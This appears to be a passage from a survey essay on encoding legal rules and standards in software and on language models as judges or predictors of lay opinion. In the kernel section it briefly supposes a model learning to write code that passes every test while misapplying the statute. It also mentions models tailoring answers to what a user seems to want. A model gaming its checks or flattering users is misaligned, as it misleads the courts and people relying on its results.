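Precedents may also contradict one another, as when one court ranks speed above recreation and another does the reverse. The original reason model fails here, because no decision could make the precedents consistent again. Canavotto examines a change that Horty suggested, under which a court need only avoid adding new contradictions. She proves that a court then always has at least one permissible decision, so the program can still sort every case into required, forbidden or permitted.

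The repaired check also takes little computation. With thirteen factors on each side, as in CATO, comparing every pair of opposing reasons would take about 67 million comparisons. In Canavotto's method, the number of comparisons depends on the number of precedents instead. With 50 precedents for each side, testing a proposed decision takes at most 150 comparisons.

### Who decides that a factor is present

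In the park example, somebody has already told the program that the scooter's speed is dangerous. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, distinguish base-level factors, whose application nobody disputes, from abstract factors, whose application people may dispute. A top speed of 45 kilometres an hour is a base-level factor, while "dangerous" is abstract.

If the court found a moped dangerous at 45 kilometres an hour, a similar scooter that can do 50 is at least as dangerous. The precedent does not show whether a scooter that can only do 20 is dangerous. A program that asks its user "Is it dangerous?" has therefore replaced one open-textured question with another. The new question is narrower, and the user can answer it without deciding how much danger matters compared with recreation. But two officials who disagree about the slow scooter will get different results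 from the same precedents.

Recording only measurements would make the inputs more reliable, but it would lose part of what the court decided. Canavotto and Horty show this with a family's decisions about ice cream, and it can happen in the park too. A cargo bicycle used for picnics, for example, might be slow but heavy enough when loaded to injure someone badly. If the program has recorded only that the moped's speed outweighed recreation, the bicycle's weight is a new factor and the precedent leaves the case open. If it has also recorded that the court thought the moped dangerous and ranked danger above recreation, the bicycle must count as a vehicle once somebody accepts that its weight makes it dangerous.

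Bench-Capon objects that analysts invented many of these intermediate concepts to organise their models, and that judges would not recognise them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the ones in CATO. The objection is weaker for the moped, because the court itself gave "dangerous" as part of its reason. It would apply to a coder who grouped noise and litter under "nuisance" when no court had, because that grouping could bind later cases to a ranking no judge had made.

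### What a machine can prove about a legal argument

Heydari and Leowald use the park example to support a larger proposal, in which a language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala. A small separate program, which they call the kernel, would then check the translation and reject anything that broke its rules. Similarly, in AI systems for mathematics, one program proposes the steps of a proof and another checks them.

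For questions with determinate answers, the proposal offers a proof that the result follows from the encoded rules. One example is calculating deadlines under the German Civil Code. If an event on 31 January 2026 starts a one-month period, the period would end on 28 February, because February has no 31st day. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. The kernel can prove that no input produces a deadline earlier than the event that started the period. Such checks could prevent expensive mistakes. Missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims in figures that Heydari and Leowald cite from a fund that covers Oregon lawyers.

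The proof does not show that the translation is right. If the language model had moved weekend deadlines forward to Tuesday instead of Monday, the kernel could still verify the wrong dates. Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap. They propose narrowing it by testing the program against worked examples from legal commentaries, generating unusual inputs automatically, and having experts review the code alongside the statute. Generated inputs can expose cases that nobody had considered, but somebody still has to know the correct answer to each.

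For open-textured questions, the kernel would check only the structure of an argument. Heydari and Leowald illustrate this with the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between the states. When Congress relies on an activity's "substantial effect" on that commerce, their encoding requires an answer to five questions:

- Is the activity economic in nature?
- Does the law require a connection to movement between states?
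- Did Congress make findings about the effect on commerce?
- Is the link to commerce too remote?
- Does the law enter an area traditionally left to the states?

The language model marks each factor as supporting the law, opposing it or neutral, and writes a justification. The kernel checks that the argument covers all five factors in the right order and that the answers are consistent with one another. This would usefully catch a brief that omitted the fourth factor.

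It would not settle whether growing marijuana at home is economic. One analysis could mark that factor as supporting the law and another as opposing it, and both could pass. The check for a justification only confirms that the field contains text, so an irrelevant paragraph would pass as easily as a sensible one. Heydari and Leowald accept that these judgements remain open, and want the system to show users exactly where it made them.

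Even the structure can involve a disputed reading of the law. The kernel enforces the rule that, if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot make a statute regulating it constitutional. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court came close to this view but said it did not need to adopt a categorical rule. A kernel that rejects every argument to the contrary would therefore settle a question the Court left open.

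Heydari and Leowald also want to use the kernel to train language models. A translation would earn full marks if it was well formed and passed its tests, partial credit if it was well formed but failed them, and nothing otherwise. They argue that a model cannot cheat such a checker. That is true of the logical checks, but a model could still learn to write code that passes every test yet applies the statute wrongly in a case the tests don't cover.

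They have not compared their design with existing legal AI, and it does not yet include the reasoning about mopeds and scooters. Their formal language is built from rules, whereas Horty's model is built from reasons, and they leave reasoning by analogy with precedents to future work. A structural check could confirm that an argument about the ambulance covered both the ambulance's speed and the emergency. Arguments for admitting it and for keeping it out could both pass, so a court would have to choose between them, and its choice would become the precedent for the next emergency vehicle.

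## Judges and GPT-5 given the same rule and the same standard

The moped precedent leaves the ambulance's case open, so a court's decision about it would be hard to predict. Lawyers generally expect judges to be more predictable when applying a rule than a standard. The legal scholars Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann tested this by giving 61 US federal judges the same lawsuit, governed in some versions by a rule and in others by a standard. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran later gave the same documents to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.

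### One accident and two states

American states have different laws about accidents. When an accident has links to more than one state, the court must choose which state's law to apply before it can award damages. It chooses using the method of the state where it sits, called the forum.

In the invented case, Beatrice Parker is badly hurt while a friend is driving her, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law lets her recover all of it, but Kansas law at the time of the experiment capped such damages at $250,000. The accident happened in one of these two states, and both friends lived in the other. The driver has since moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, where the lawsuit takes place.

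```
Wyoming:       law = state where the accident happened
South Dakota:  law = state with the most significant relationship
                     to the accident and the parties
```

A program can apply Wyoming's rule once it has the place of the accident. South Dakota's standard contains an undefined condition, but Klerman and Spamann thought that in a case like this one, South Dakota's precedents clearly pointed to the state where both parties lived when the accident happened.

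In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) varied the forum, the state where the accident happened, and which party deserved more sympathy. A party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another. Each of the three factors had two options, which made eight versions of the case, and each judge received one. Moving the accident across the state line reversed the result that the law required but left Parker's injuries the same.

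The judges had 50 minutes to take over the case from a colleague who had fallen ill. They received his findings, a brief from each side, and the full text of every case and statute the briefs cited. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results.

### What the judges decided

Overall, 52% of the judges reached the result the researchers had coded as correct. Ten of the 13 judges applying Wyoming's rule did so (77%), compared with 22 of the 48 applying South Dakota's standard (46%).

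| Forum | State of the accident | Result coded as correct | Judges who reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska law, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas law, cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska law, no cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas law, cap | 6 of 23 |

The gap between the forums is what most lawyers would expect, but only 13 judges decided under the rule. If two of them had decided the other way, the rate under the rule would have fallen from 77% to 62%. Klerman and Spamann concluded that they had "at best weak evidence" that the law affected the judges' decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. In a draft of the article, Klerman and Spamann (2021) had described the evidence about rules and standards as stronger.

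The judges' results depended at least as much on the cap. Twenty-three of 33 judges reached the correct result when it was full compensation, but only 9 of 28 did when it was the cap. Sympathy for Parker does not explain this, because 33% of judges applied the cap when the driver was the more sympathetic party and 29% did when Parker was. The judges may have thought it unfair to deny an injured person two-thirds of her damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including Kansas's in 2019, after the experiment.

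The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of the law's form from the effect of its content. A judge who always preferred the law of the place of the accident would score 100% in Wyoming and zero in South Dakota, even if he respected rules and standards equally. Some judges may have had this preference. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann reported with some surprise that judges under the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. In the table, 26 of 48 did. Adding a forum with a fixed rule that applies the law of the parties' shared home state would help separate the two explanations.

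These judges also had no clerks or colleagues to consult, and no higher court would review their decisions. They might follow the law more closely in a real case, where the losing side can appeal.

### GPT-5's 200 decisions

Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that they ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight versions in 2025, when it was OpenAI's newest model. They told it in the prompt that it was a federal district judge and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to the damages. They gave it all the documents the judges had at once and required a decision with a one-paragraph explanation.

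GPT-5 reached the result coded as correct in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, regardless of which party was more sympathetic. It did so again when Posner and Saran changed the prompt to say that the case was part of an experiment and that they had chosen its details deliberately.

Two hundred runs of one model are weaker evidence than decisions by 200 judges would be. Posner and Saran compare the runs to asking the same person the same question repeatedly. The runs also covered only the four legally different situations in the table above. GPT-5 was very reliable on this lawsuit, but it might be less reliable on a different one.

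The original study might also have been in GPT-5's training data. When Posner and Saran asked the model where the documents came from, it could not identify the study and several times confidently credited another legal scholar, Cass Sunstein.

They repeated the experiment with seven other models:

| Decision-maker | Decisions coded as correct | Rule compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No difference |
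| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No difference |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Better under the rule |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Better under the rule |
| o4-mini | 79% | No clear difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Better under the rule |
| Judges | 52% | Better under the rule, on weak evidence |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No clear difference |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Better under the standard |

GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the parties lived, even in Wyoming, where that was irrelevant. As a result, it was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule. A perfect score under the standard therefore doesn't prove that a model weighed anything. GPT-5 did better, since it changed its answer when the forum changed.

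GPT-4o made all 21 of its errors under the standard, in the version where the correct result was to apply the cap. Seven of those 21 opinions mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. It seems that older models, like the judges, were more likely to avoid an unattractive result when the law was loosely worded.

### What counts as a mistake under a standard

To score the decisions, Klerman and Spamann needed a correct answer for every version. Wyoming's rule supplies one. South Dakota's standard comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, a summary of American law that many courts follow. It has courts consider links such as where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. A comment adds that when both parties live in the same state, "it would seem" that this state "is likely to be" the one with the most significant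 relationship on damages.

The judges' documents included two South Dakota Supreme Court decisions that adopted this comment. In one, a South Dakotan fell from the steps of a South Dakota company's bus in Missouri, and the court applied South Dakota law. In the other, one Nebraskan defamed another in a letter sent to South Dakota, and the court applied Nebraska law. Klerman and Spamann suggested that applying the law of the parties' shared home state had "morphed into a rule", as Kaplow thought a standard could.

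Posner and Saran disagree, because they read the Restatement and the cases as allowing a court to depart from the law of the parties' home state for various reasons, including its view of which state has the better law. One judge in the experiment chose Kansas law because the car rental, the accident and much of Parker's medical treatment had all been in Kansas, and found the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. Posner and Saran are not sure the judge was wrong.

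Horty's logic of precedent supports them on this point. The two South Dakota decisions ranked a shared home and a relationship centred there above the place of the injury, but did not rank them above the place of the injury, the place of the car rental and months of hospital treatment combined. If a court accepts the rental and the treatment as relevant factors, precedent permits either result.

But many of the judges who departed from the expected answer were plainly confused. Posner and Saran read the opinions of the 26 judges who departed from it in South Dakota. Fourteen of them said that the parties lived in different states, because the driver had moved after the accident. The Restatement looks at where people lived when the accident happened, so these judges were wrong on any view of the standard. If the other 12 all used their discretion properly, 34 of the 48 judges (71%) acted within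 the law, which is close to the 77% under the rule. The 71% is probably too high, because the judge who found the shared home trivial also supposed that the driver had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there, which Posner and Saran's appendix lists as a factual error.

Even Wyoming's rule left some room for argument. Both judges who refused to apply the Kansas cap under it relied on a public policy exception, which lets a court reject another state's law that it finds seriously objectionable. The researchers counted these decisions as errors. If Wyoming's courts would recognise the exception in such a case, the rule is defeasible, and code that applied it without exception would be wrong.

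A coder could get a perfect score in this experiment with a very short program:

```
if forum == "Wyoming":
    law = state_of_accident
if forum == "South Dakota":
    law = state_where_both_parties_lived_at_the_accident
```

GPT-5 did something harder than this, because it had to find the relevant facts and law in a long file from which many judges got the date of residence wrong. But we cannot tell from the scores whether it applied South Dakota's standard or the rule in the last line of the program. Under Posner and Saran's reading of the law, none of GPT-5's decisions was wrong, since choosing the shared home state is always permitted. Any error would be in treating that choice as compulsory.

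### A predictable standard or a disguised rule

On a favourable reading, GPT-5 made the standard as predictable as the rule. If courts used such a model, an insurer could run it on the facts of an accident and learn the result without paying a lawyer to predict it. McGinnis expected better legal prediction to favour standards in this way.

Research on sentencing, where judges have wide discretion, also finds that models are more consistent than people. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this as a sign of accuracy, but measuring accuracy by distance from the average counts every use of discretion as an error, much as the scoring in the South Dakota cases did. If three judges would sentence the same offender to two, four and six years,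 a model that chose four and a half would be closer to the average than two of the judges, even if the judge who chose two years had noticed something important about the offender.

The less favourable reading is that models apply standards as if they were rules. The best evidence for it is Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced legal rules against what seemed just in each case. Models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models instructed to decide justly ignored the law. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would do or to consider sympathy for the parties, but they were still much more rigid than people.

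An earlier pair of experiments supports the same conclusion. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. A general had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and others received one for reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and had joined a reconciliation commission, or unrepentant and mocked the tribunal.

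The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the two defendants' conviction rates on appeal differed by 45 percentage points. Yet none of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, ran this case 100 times with GPT-4o, which worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the originals were too long. The model followed the precedent and mostly ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in a repeat of the experiment. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while about 40% of the judges did. The precedent was only persuasive, meaning a court could lawfully decline to follow it, so here too the judges' departures were not necessarily errors. GPT-4o did not treat the precedent as an absolute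 rule, since it still upheld convictions more often than the students did when the precedent supported reversal.

Training may explain some of this rigidity. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out other influences. The war-crimes judges' opinions, for example, discuss precedent but never the defendant's remorse, so remorse would be missing from what a model learned from them.

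For the war-crimes case, the answer might well be yes, since most people would not want a conviction to depend on whether judges liked the defendant. Departing from the expected result is easier to defend in the accident case, where the standard requires the court to weigh several links between the states and the parties. A judge applying the law faithfully can ignore irrelevant facts, but not facts that the standard makes relevant.

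The two readings of GPT-5's score can both be true. If every court applied a standard by looking only at where the parties lived, the standard would be highly predictable because it had become a rule. To test whether GPT-5 treats the standard this way, researchers could keep the friends' shared home in Nebraska and add more and more links to Kansas, for example that the friends work there, met there and insured the car there. If GPT-5 chose Nebraska however many links the researchers added, it would be applying a rule. If it switched to Kansas at roughly the point where experienced judges did, it would be weighing the links as the standard requires.

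Predictability may also depend on which model a court uses. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract. In each case a better deal had come along, and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the basic version, two of the models were almost perfectly consistent but gave opposite answers. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9% of the time. The experiment asked for advice, so the models did not have to apply a legal standard as a court would.

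GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may have agreed about South Dakota because the Restatement's comment and two precedents supported the same answer. Many disputes about "reasonable care" have no such guidance, which is one reason researchers have compared models' judgements of what is reasonable with ordinary people's. If a legislature let courts use any approved model for such disputes, the choice of model could decide the case. Requiring every court to use the same model would solve that problem, but whoever chose the model would then settle questions that the legislature had left to judges.

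## Predicting what people call reasonable: Arbel's trials with language models

Unlike the judges in the South Dakota case, a jury deciding whether a driver took reasonable care often has little more than the facts and its own sense of how people should behave. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tests whether language models can predict that sense. If they can, a program could get a value for "reasonable" without asking an official or using a formula the coder made up.

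Arbel opens with a Pepsi advertisement that offered a fighter jet for 7,000,000 reward points. John Leonard collected the points and asked for the jet. The judge ruled against him because no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as an offer, but she had no evidence of how the teenagers it was aimed at had understood it. Such evidence is expensive. Arbel cites estimates that a survey costs the US government about $65,000 and a full mock trial costs a litigant about $50,000.

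### Trials on simulated people

Arbel ran randomized trials on language models instead of asking them to define "reasonable", because a model could answer that question by reciting a textbook. A model starts each session with no memory of the others, so he treated each session as a new participant. If a user asked about several versions of a case in one session, the model might adjust its answers to what the user seemed to want. Arbel changed one feature of a story between groups of sessions, measured how far the average answer moved, and compared the shift with results from an earlier experiment on people. His three studies produced more than 10,000 simulated judgments. In many sessions the model played an invented person, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who owns her home and leans Democrat.

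The negligence study repeats an experiment that Christopher Jaeger published in 2021. Participants read about four accidents in which somebody had skipped a precaution. They said whether that person was negligent and how sure they were, and the two answers together gave a score on a 21-point scale. Jaeger varied whether most people take the precaution and whether it is cheap or expensive.

Economists expect the cost to matter. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, skipping a precaution is negligent when

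*B* < *PL*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* the loss if the accident happens. If there is a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, *PL* is $200, so skipping a $100 precaution is negligent but skipping a $300 one is not.

Jaeger's participants scored people about 5 points higher for negligence when the skipped precaution was common, but its cost had no statistically significant effect. Arbel gave the same stories to 12 models and collected 5,595 usable answers. Most of the models also judged people more harshly for skipping a common precaution, and cost again made no significant difference. Arbel finds this striking because the legal and economic texts in the models' training data tend to emphasise cost.

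The models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's, but much less. The closest model shifted by 2.6 points when answering as invented people, about half as much as Jaeger's participants. The average shift across all 12 models seems to have been only 0.91 points, and for some models the effect was not statistically significant. Like people, the models showed no effect of cost, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because a model whose answers did not depend on the story would also show no effect.

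### Fine print and lies

The contract study uses a story about a customer who finds a $2.99 charge on a bank statement. The seller had said, aloud and in writing, that there would be no such charge, but the fine print allowed it. In the original experiment, Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers compared the views of 56 lay people with those of 55 people with legal training. The lay people thought that the customer had consented to a greater degree and that a court was more likely to enforce the charge.

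Arbel counted a model as resembling lay people if its average answer was within one standard deviation of theirs. Most of the 12 models met this test on whether a court would enforce the charge, half met it on whether the charge was fair, and about four met it on consent. Some resembled the lawyers instead. Llama 3 70B, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro did consistently well.

One standard deviation is a generous margin. Each model simulated 57 people, and two samples of about that size from the same population would normally have averages within 0.4 standard deviations of each other. A model could therefore pass even if it clearly differed from lay people. Arbel also used a stricter equivalence test, which some models passed.

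The study of consent repeats another of Sommers's experiments. A customer buys an item only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version the shop assistant lies about what the item is, and in the other about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points would matter more to the customer, yet they also thought he consented more fully when told that lie than when told the lie about the item. A model could hardly predict this odd combination from a definition of consent.

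Only two of the nine models Arbel tested appear to have reproduced both halves of it. If each model had answered the two questions by tossing a coin for each, about two of the nine would have matched. Arbel treats the result as exploratory. His trials give fair evidence that many models have learned how much custom matters to people, but much weaker evidence that they share people's sense of what is reasonable.

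### A predictor in place of an undefined condition

Arbel wants judges to use models to check their intuitions, much as they use a dictionary, and not to decide cases. A coder could go further and have a model supply the condition that the invented benefit left undefined:

```
share = predicted share of people who would call payment reasonable
reasonable_to_pay = share > 0.5
payable = (reasonable_to_pay) and (resident)
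```

An official would now enter only the claimant's circumstances. But the coder would have decided whose opinions count, how to word the question, and that a bare majority is enough, none of which the statute settles.

Arbel argues that knowing which factors influence people is often more important than knowing how strongly. That may be true for research, but a program that has to reach a result also needs to know the strength. Suppose a score above 10 means "negligent", and people would give a driver 7 for skipping a rare precaution. If the precaution is common, they add 5 points, and the driver is negligent with a score of 12. A model that also starts at 7 but adds only 2.6 gives a score of 9.6, so the driver is not negligent. Researchers could correct the model by surveying people about similar cases, but they would need to check that the same correction worked for new ones.

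### What people do, approve of and ought to do

Even a perfect predictor of opinion would follow the law correctly only if "reasonable" meant what people think is reasonable. Sheppard (2021) points out in *The Reasonableness Machine* that standards are loose enough for lawyers to interpret them in several ways, some of them close to formulas.

Suppose most drivers pass a school at 35 miles an hour, most people surveyed say 30 is reasonable, and slowing to 20 would prevent most serious injuries but add a few seconds to the trip.

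| Meaning of "reasonable" | How to find out | Speed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| What people do | Measure their conduct | 35 |
| What people approve of | Ask them, or predict their answers | 30 |
| What people ought to do | Weigh the reasons for and against | Perhaps 20 |

Sheppard considers average conduct a fringe interpretation of the negligence standard, but a tempting one because it is comparatively easy to automate. A model that predicts opinions is a poor way to measure how people drive, and a roadside speed sensor would be better, because people may disapprove of their own driving.

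Predicting people's opinions most directly shows what they approve of. This is close to what Sheppard calls conventionalism, a more mainstream interpretation of reasonableness based on a community's shared norms. He expected automating it to become affordable as technology improved, and Arbel's trials are a step towards that. But a model learns the norms of the period its training text comes from. It also tends to reproduce the majority's view, which is a problem because critics already say that the "reasonable person" has really been a reasonable man.

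Predicting people's opinions does not establish what people ought to do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Jaeger's participants were more lenient when few people took a precaution, so an accurate model of their opinions might well predict that they would excuse the owners.

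A program can calculate Hand's formula, which is one account of what people ought to do. But somebody has to assign a value to a child's injury before the program can weigh it against a few seconds' delay, and people who accept the formula may still disagree about that value.

Sheppard also points out that jurors take part in government when they decide whether a stranger was careful. Replacing them with a machine would end this, however accurate the machine was and whichever meaning a court adopted. Jurors can also change their minds as they discuss a case, whereas Arbel's simulated people each answered alone.

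### A trampoline as landscaping

Judges have already asked models the related question of how ordinary people understand a word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor's insurance covered "landscaping", and he had installed a trampoline set into the ground. Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court found that dictionaries did not settle whether this was landscaping, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman describe the separate opinion in which he explained this. He thought models worth considering because they are trained on huge amounts of ordinary language. He also recognised that they can produce false information and miss speech nobody writes down, and that lawyers might try to manipulate them. The answers did not affect the outcome, which depended on other points.

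Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the court published the decision. About a year later, Nielsen and colleagues repeated Newsom's questions and found that the answers had changed as Google updated its models. Dictionaries also change between editions, but readers can still look up the old ones.

In a later case, Newsom asked several models many times about the phrase "physically restrained" and looked for what the answers had in common. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, mention a 2025 case in Washington, DC, in which judges disagreed about whether everyone knows that a hot car is dangerous for a dog and cited competing ChatGPT answers.

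### One question in nine wordings

If a model's answer reflects how people understand a word, it should not change when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. Earlier researchers had collected about 30 human answers to each dispute. Purushothama, Min and colleagues put each one to 15 models in nine wordings, such as asking whether John is covered, "yes or no", asking the same question with "no or yes", and asking "do you disagree" that John is not covered. The models ranged from the small GPT-2 to GPT-4 and included versions of Llama 3, Gemma, OLMo and Ministral.

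Models gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes. This is a severe test, because some wordings contain double negatives that confuse people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, a model's verdicts all matched in only 33% of cases. Asking Llama 3 70B whether it agreed that the person was "not covered", instead of "covered", changed the share of disputes it decided in the policyholder's favour by more than 40 percentage points.

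The table shows how many of the 138 disputes got the same verdict across the wordings. The last column gives each model's best rate of predicting the majority human answer. This rate overstates how well the models predict, because the researchers chose the best wording and used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no.

| Model | Same verdict in all nine | Same verdict in at least seven | Best match with people |
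|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 125 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B, trained to follow instructions | 0 | 80 | 79% |
| Gemma 7B, trained to follow instructions | 0 | 98 | 60% |
| A program that always answers "covered" | 138 | 138 | 61% |

Stability is not enough, as the last row shows. A program that ignores the question is perfectly stable and slightly outperforms Gemma on this measure.

GPT-4's answers were mostly stable, but they could be confidently wrong about what people would think. In one dispute, a sculptor filled her bath with paint, and the bath cracked and leaked. Her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage.

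By 2026 all of these models were old or small. Purushothama and colleagues report a follow-up by other researchers using similar disputes. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were fairly stable under rewording, but they still matched people's answers poorly. Better models may therefore become consistent across wordings, as GPT-5's consistency on the choice-of-law standard also suggests, and still not predict people's opinions well.

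Other evidence is more favourable. Martínez tested GPT-4 on real disputes about meaning, found that it agreed with the majority of lay people 78% of the time, and concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. This is a fair argument for letting a judge consult a model. But if a program decided cases by itself, there would be no judge to notice its mistakes.

### One answer to an open question

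Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that even a stable and accurate model could mislead a court. Newsom's question assumed that "landscaping" had one correct meaning for the model to find. The word might mean making land look attractive, looking after plants, or altering the ground for any purpose. A trampoline set into the ground fits the last meaning much better than the others. A judge who chooses between them has to give public reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal. One model's answer, that installing the trampoline could be "considered part of landscaping", instead read like a report of fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate meanings and bypasses the argument over which to choose.

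Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to settle on one meaning, as judges do. They worry that millions of people may consult the same few models, treat the answer as final, and have nobody to appeal to. They think the result could be worse if every model gave the same answer, because the agreement would hide that there had been a choice.

This objection applies less to a predictor that reports a share instead of answering yes or no, because "55% of people would call this landscaping" shows that people disagree. But the share has to be accurate, and GPT-4 strongly preferred paying the sculptor when five people in six disagreed. The figure would also leave out people's reasons, which a court needs to decide whether the majority is right.

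A program could also use a model's instability as a warning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system for moderating online content in which a model applies several wordings of the same policy and refers the case to people when the verdicts conflict. A legal program could work in the same way:

```
verdicts = answers to the same question in nine wordings
if all nine agree: use the verdict
else: refer to an official
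```

With the models from the 2025 experiment, this program would send almost every dispute to an official. With a more consistent model, it would send fewer, but that model might also give the same answer nine times to a question on which people are evenly divided. The program therefore detects variation in the model's answers, which may not match disagreement among people.

### Predictions as evidence that the other side can test

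Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence. In their experiment on gaps in contracts, they took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked lay people, experienced lawyers and language models to choose what it had been. The lay people were right about half the time, the lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, but they still did better than the human groups.

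Under Arbel and Hoffman's proposal, a party that relies on a prediction must disclose the model, its version, the exact question, the settings, and whether the model could search the internet. The other side can then ask its own question or use another model. The judge can require further tests or appoint a neutral expert, and should punish anyone who fabricates a result. A judge who privately asks a model about the parties' contract has in effect ordered an expert report that nobody can cross-examine, so they would require the judge to tell the parties beforehand. They do not recommend that models write judgments.

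Arbel and Hoffman also answer the complaint that a model's verdict depends on how the question is worded. The law professor Jonathan Choi had tested five contract disputes in 2,000 wordings each and concluded that models were unreliable judges. They calculate that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of wordings in two of the disputes, 2 to 9% in a third, and 28 to 52% in the other two. If both sides can test different wordings, a court would probably discover whether the verdict in its case depends on them.

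Arbel and Hoffman add that, in another part of Choi's work, individual people were about as far from the average human answer as the models were. Researchers survey many people because one person is a poor guide to what everyone thinks, so doing as well as an individual is a low bar for a tool meant to replace a survey.

The 88% result for contracts does not apply to reasonable care. The researchers could check each prediction against what the parties had written, but nobody has written down how fast a careful driver would have passed the school. A survey could check a prediction about what people approve of. That prediction would be one piece of evidence about what the driver ought to have done, and a jury could reject it, as Hand rejected the tug operators' custom.

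Businesses could agree on a model in advance, in what Arbel and Hoffman call a "Choice of Model" clause, and run it on a draft contract to see how it would fill the gaps. A pedestrian hit by a car has signed no such clause, so a court would need another justification for using a model's prediction against her.
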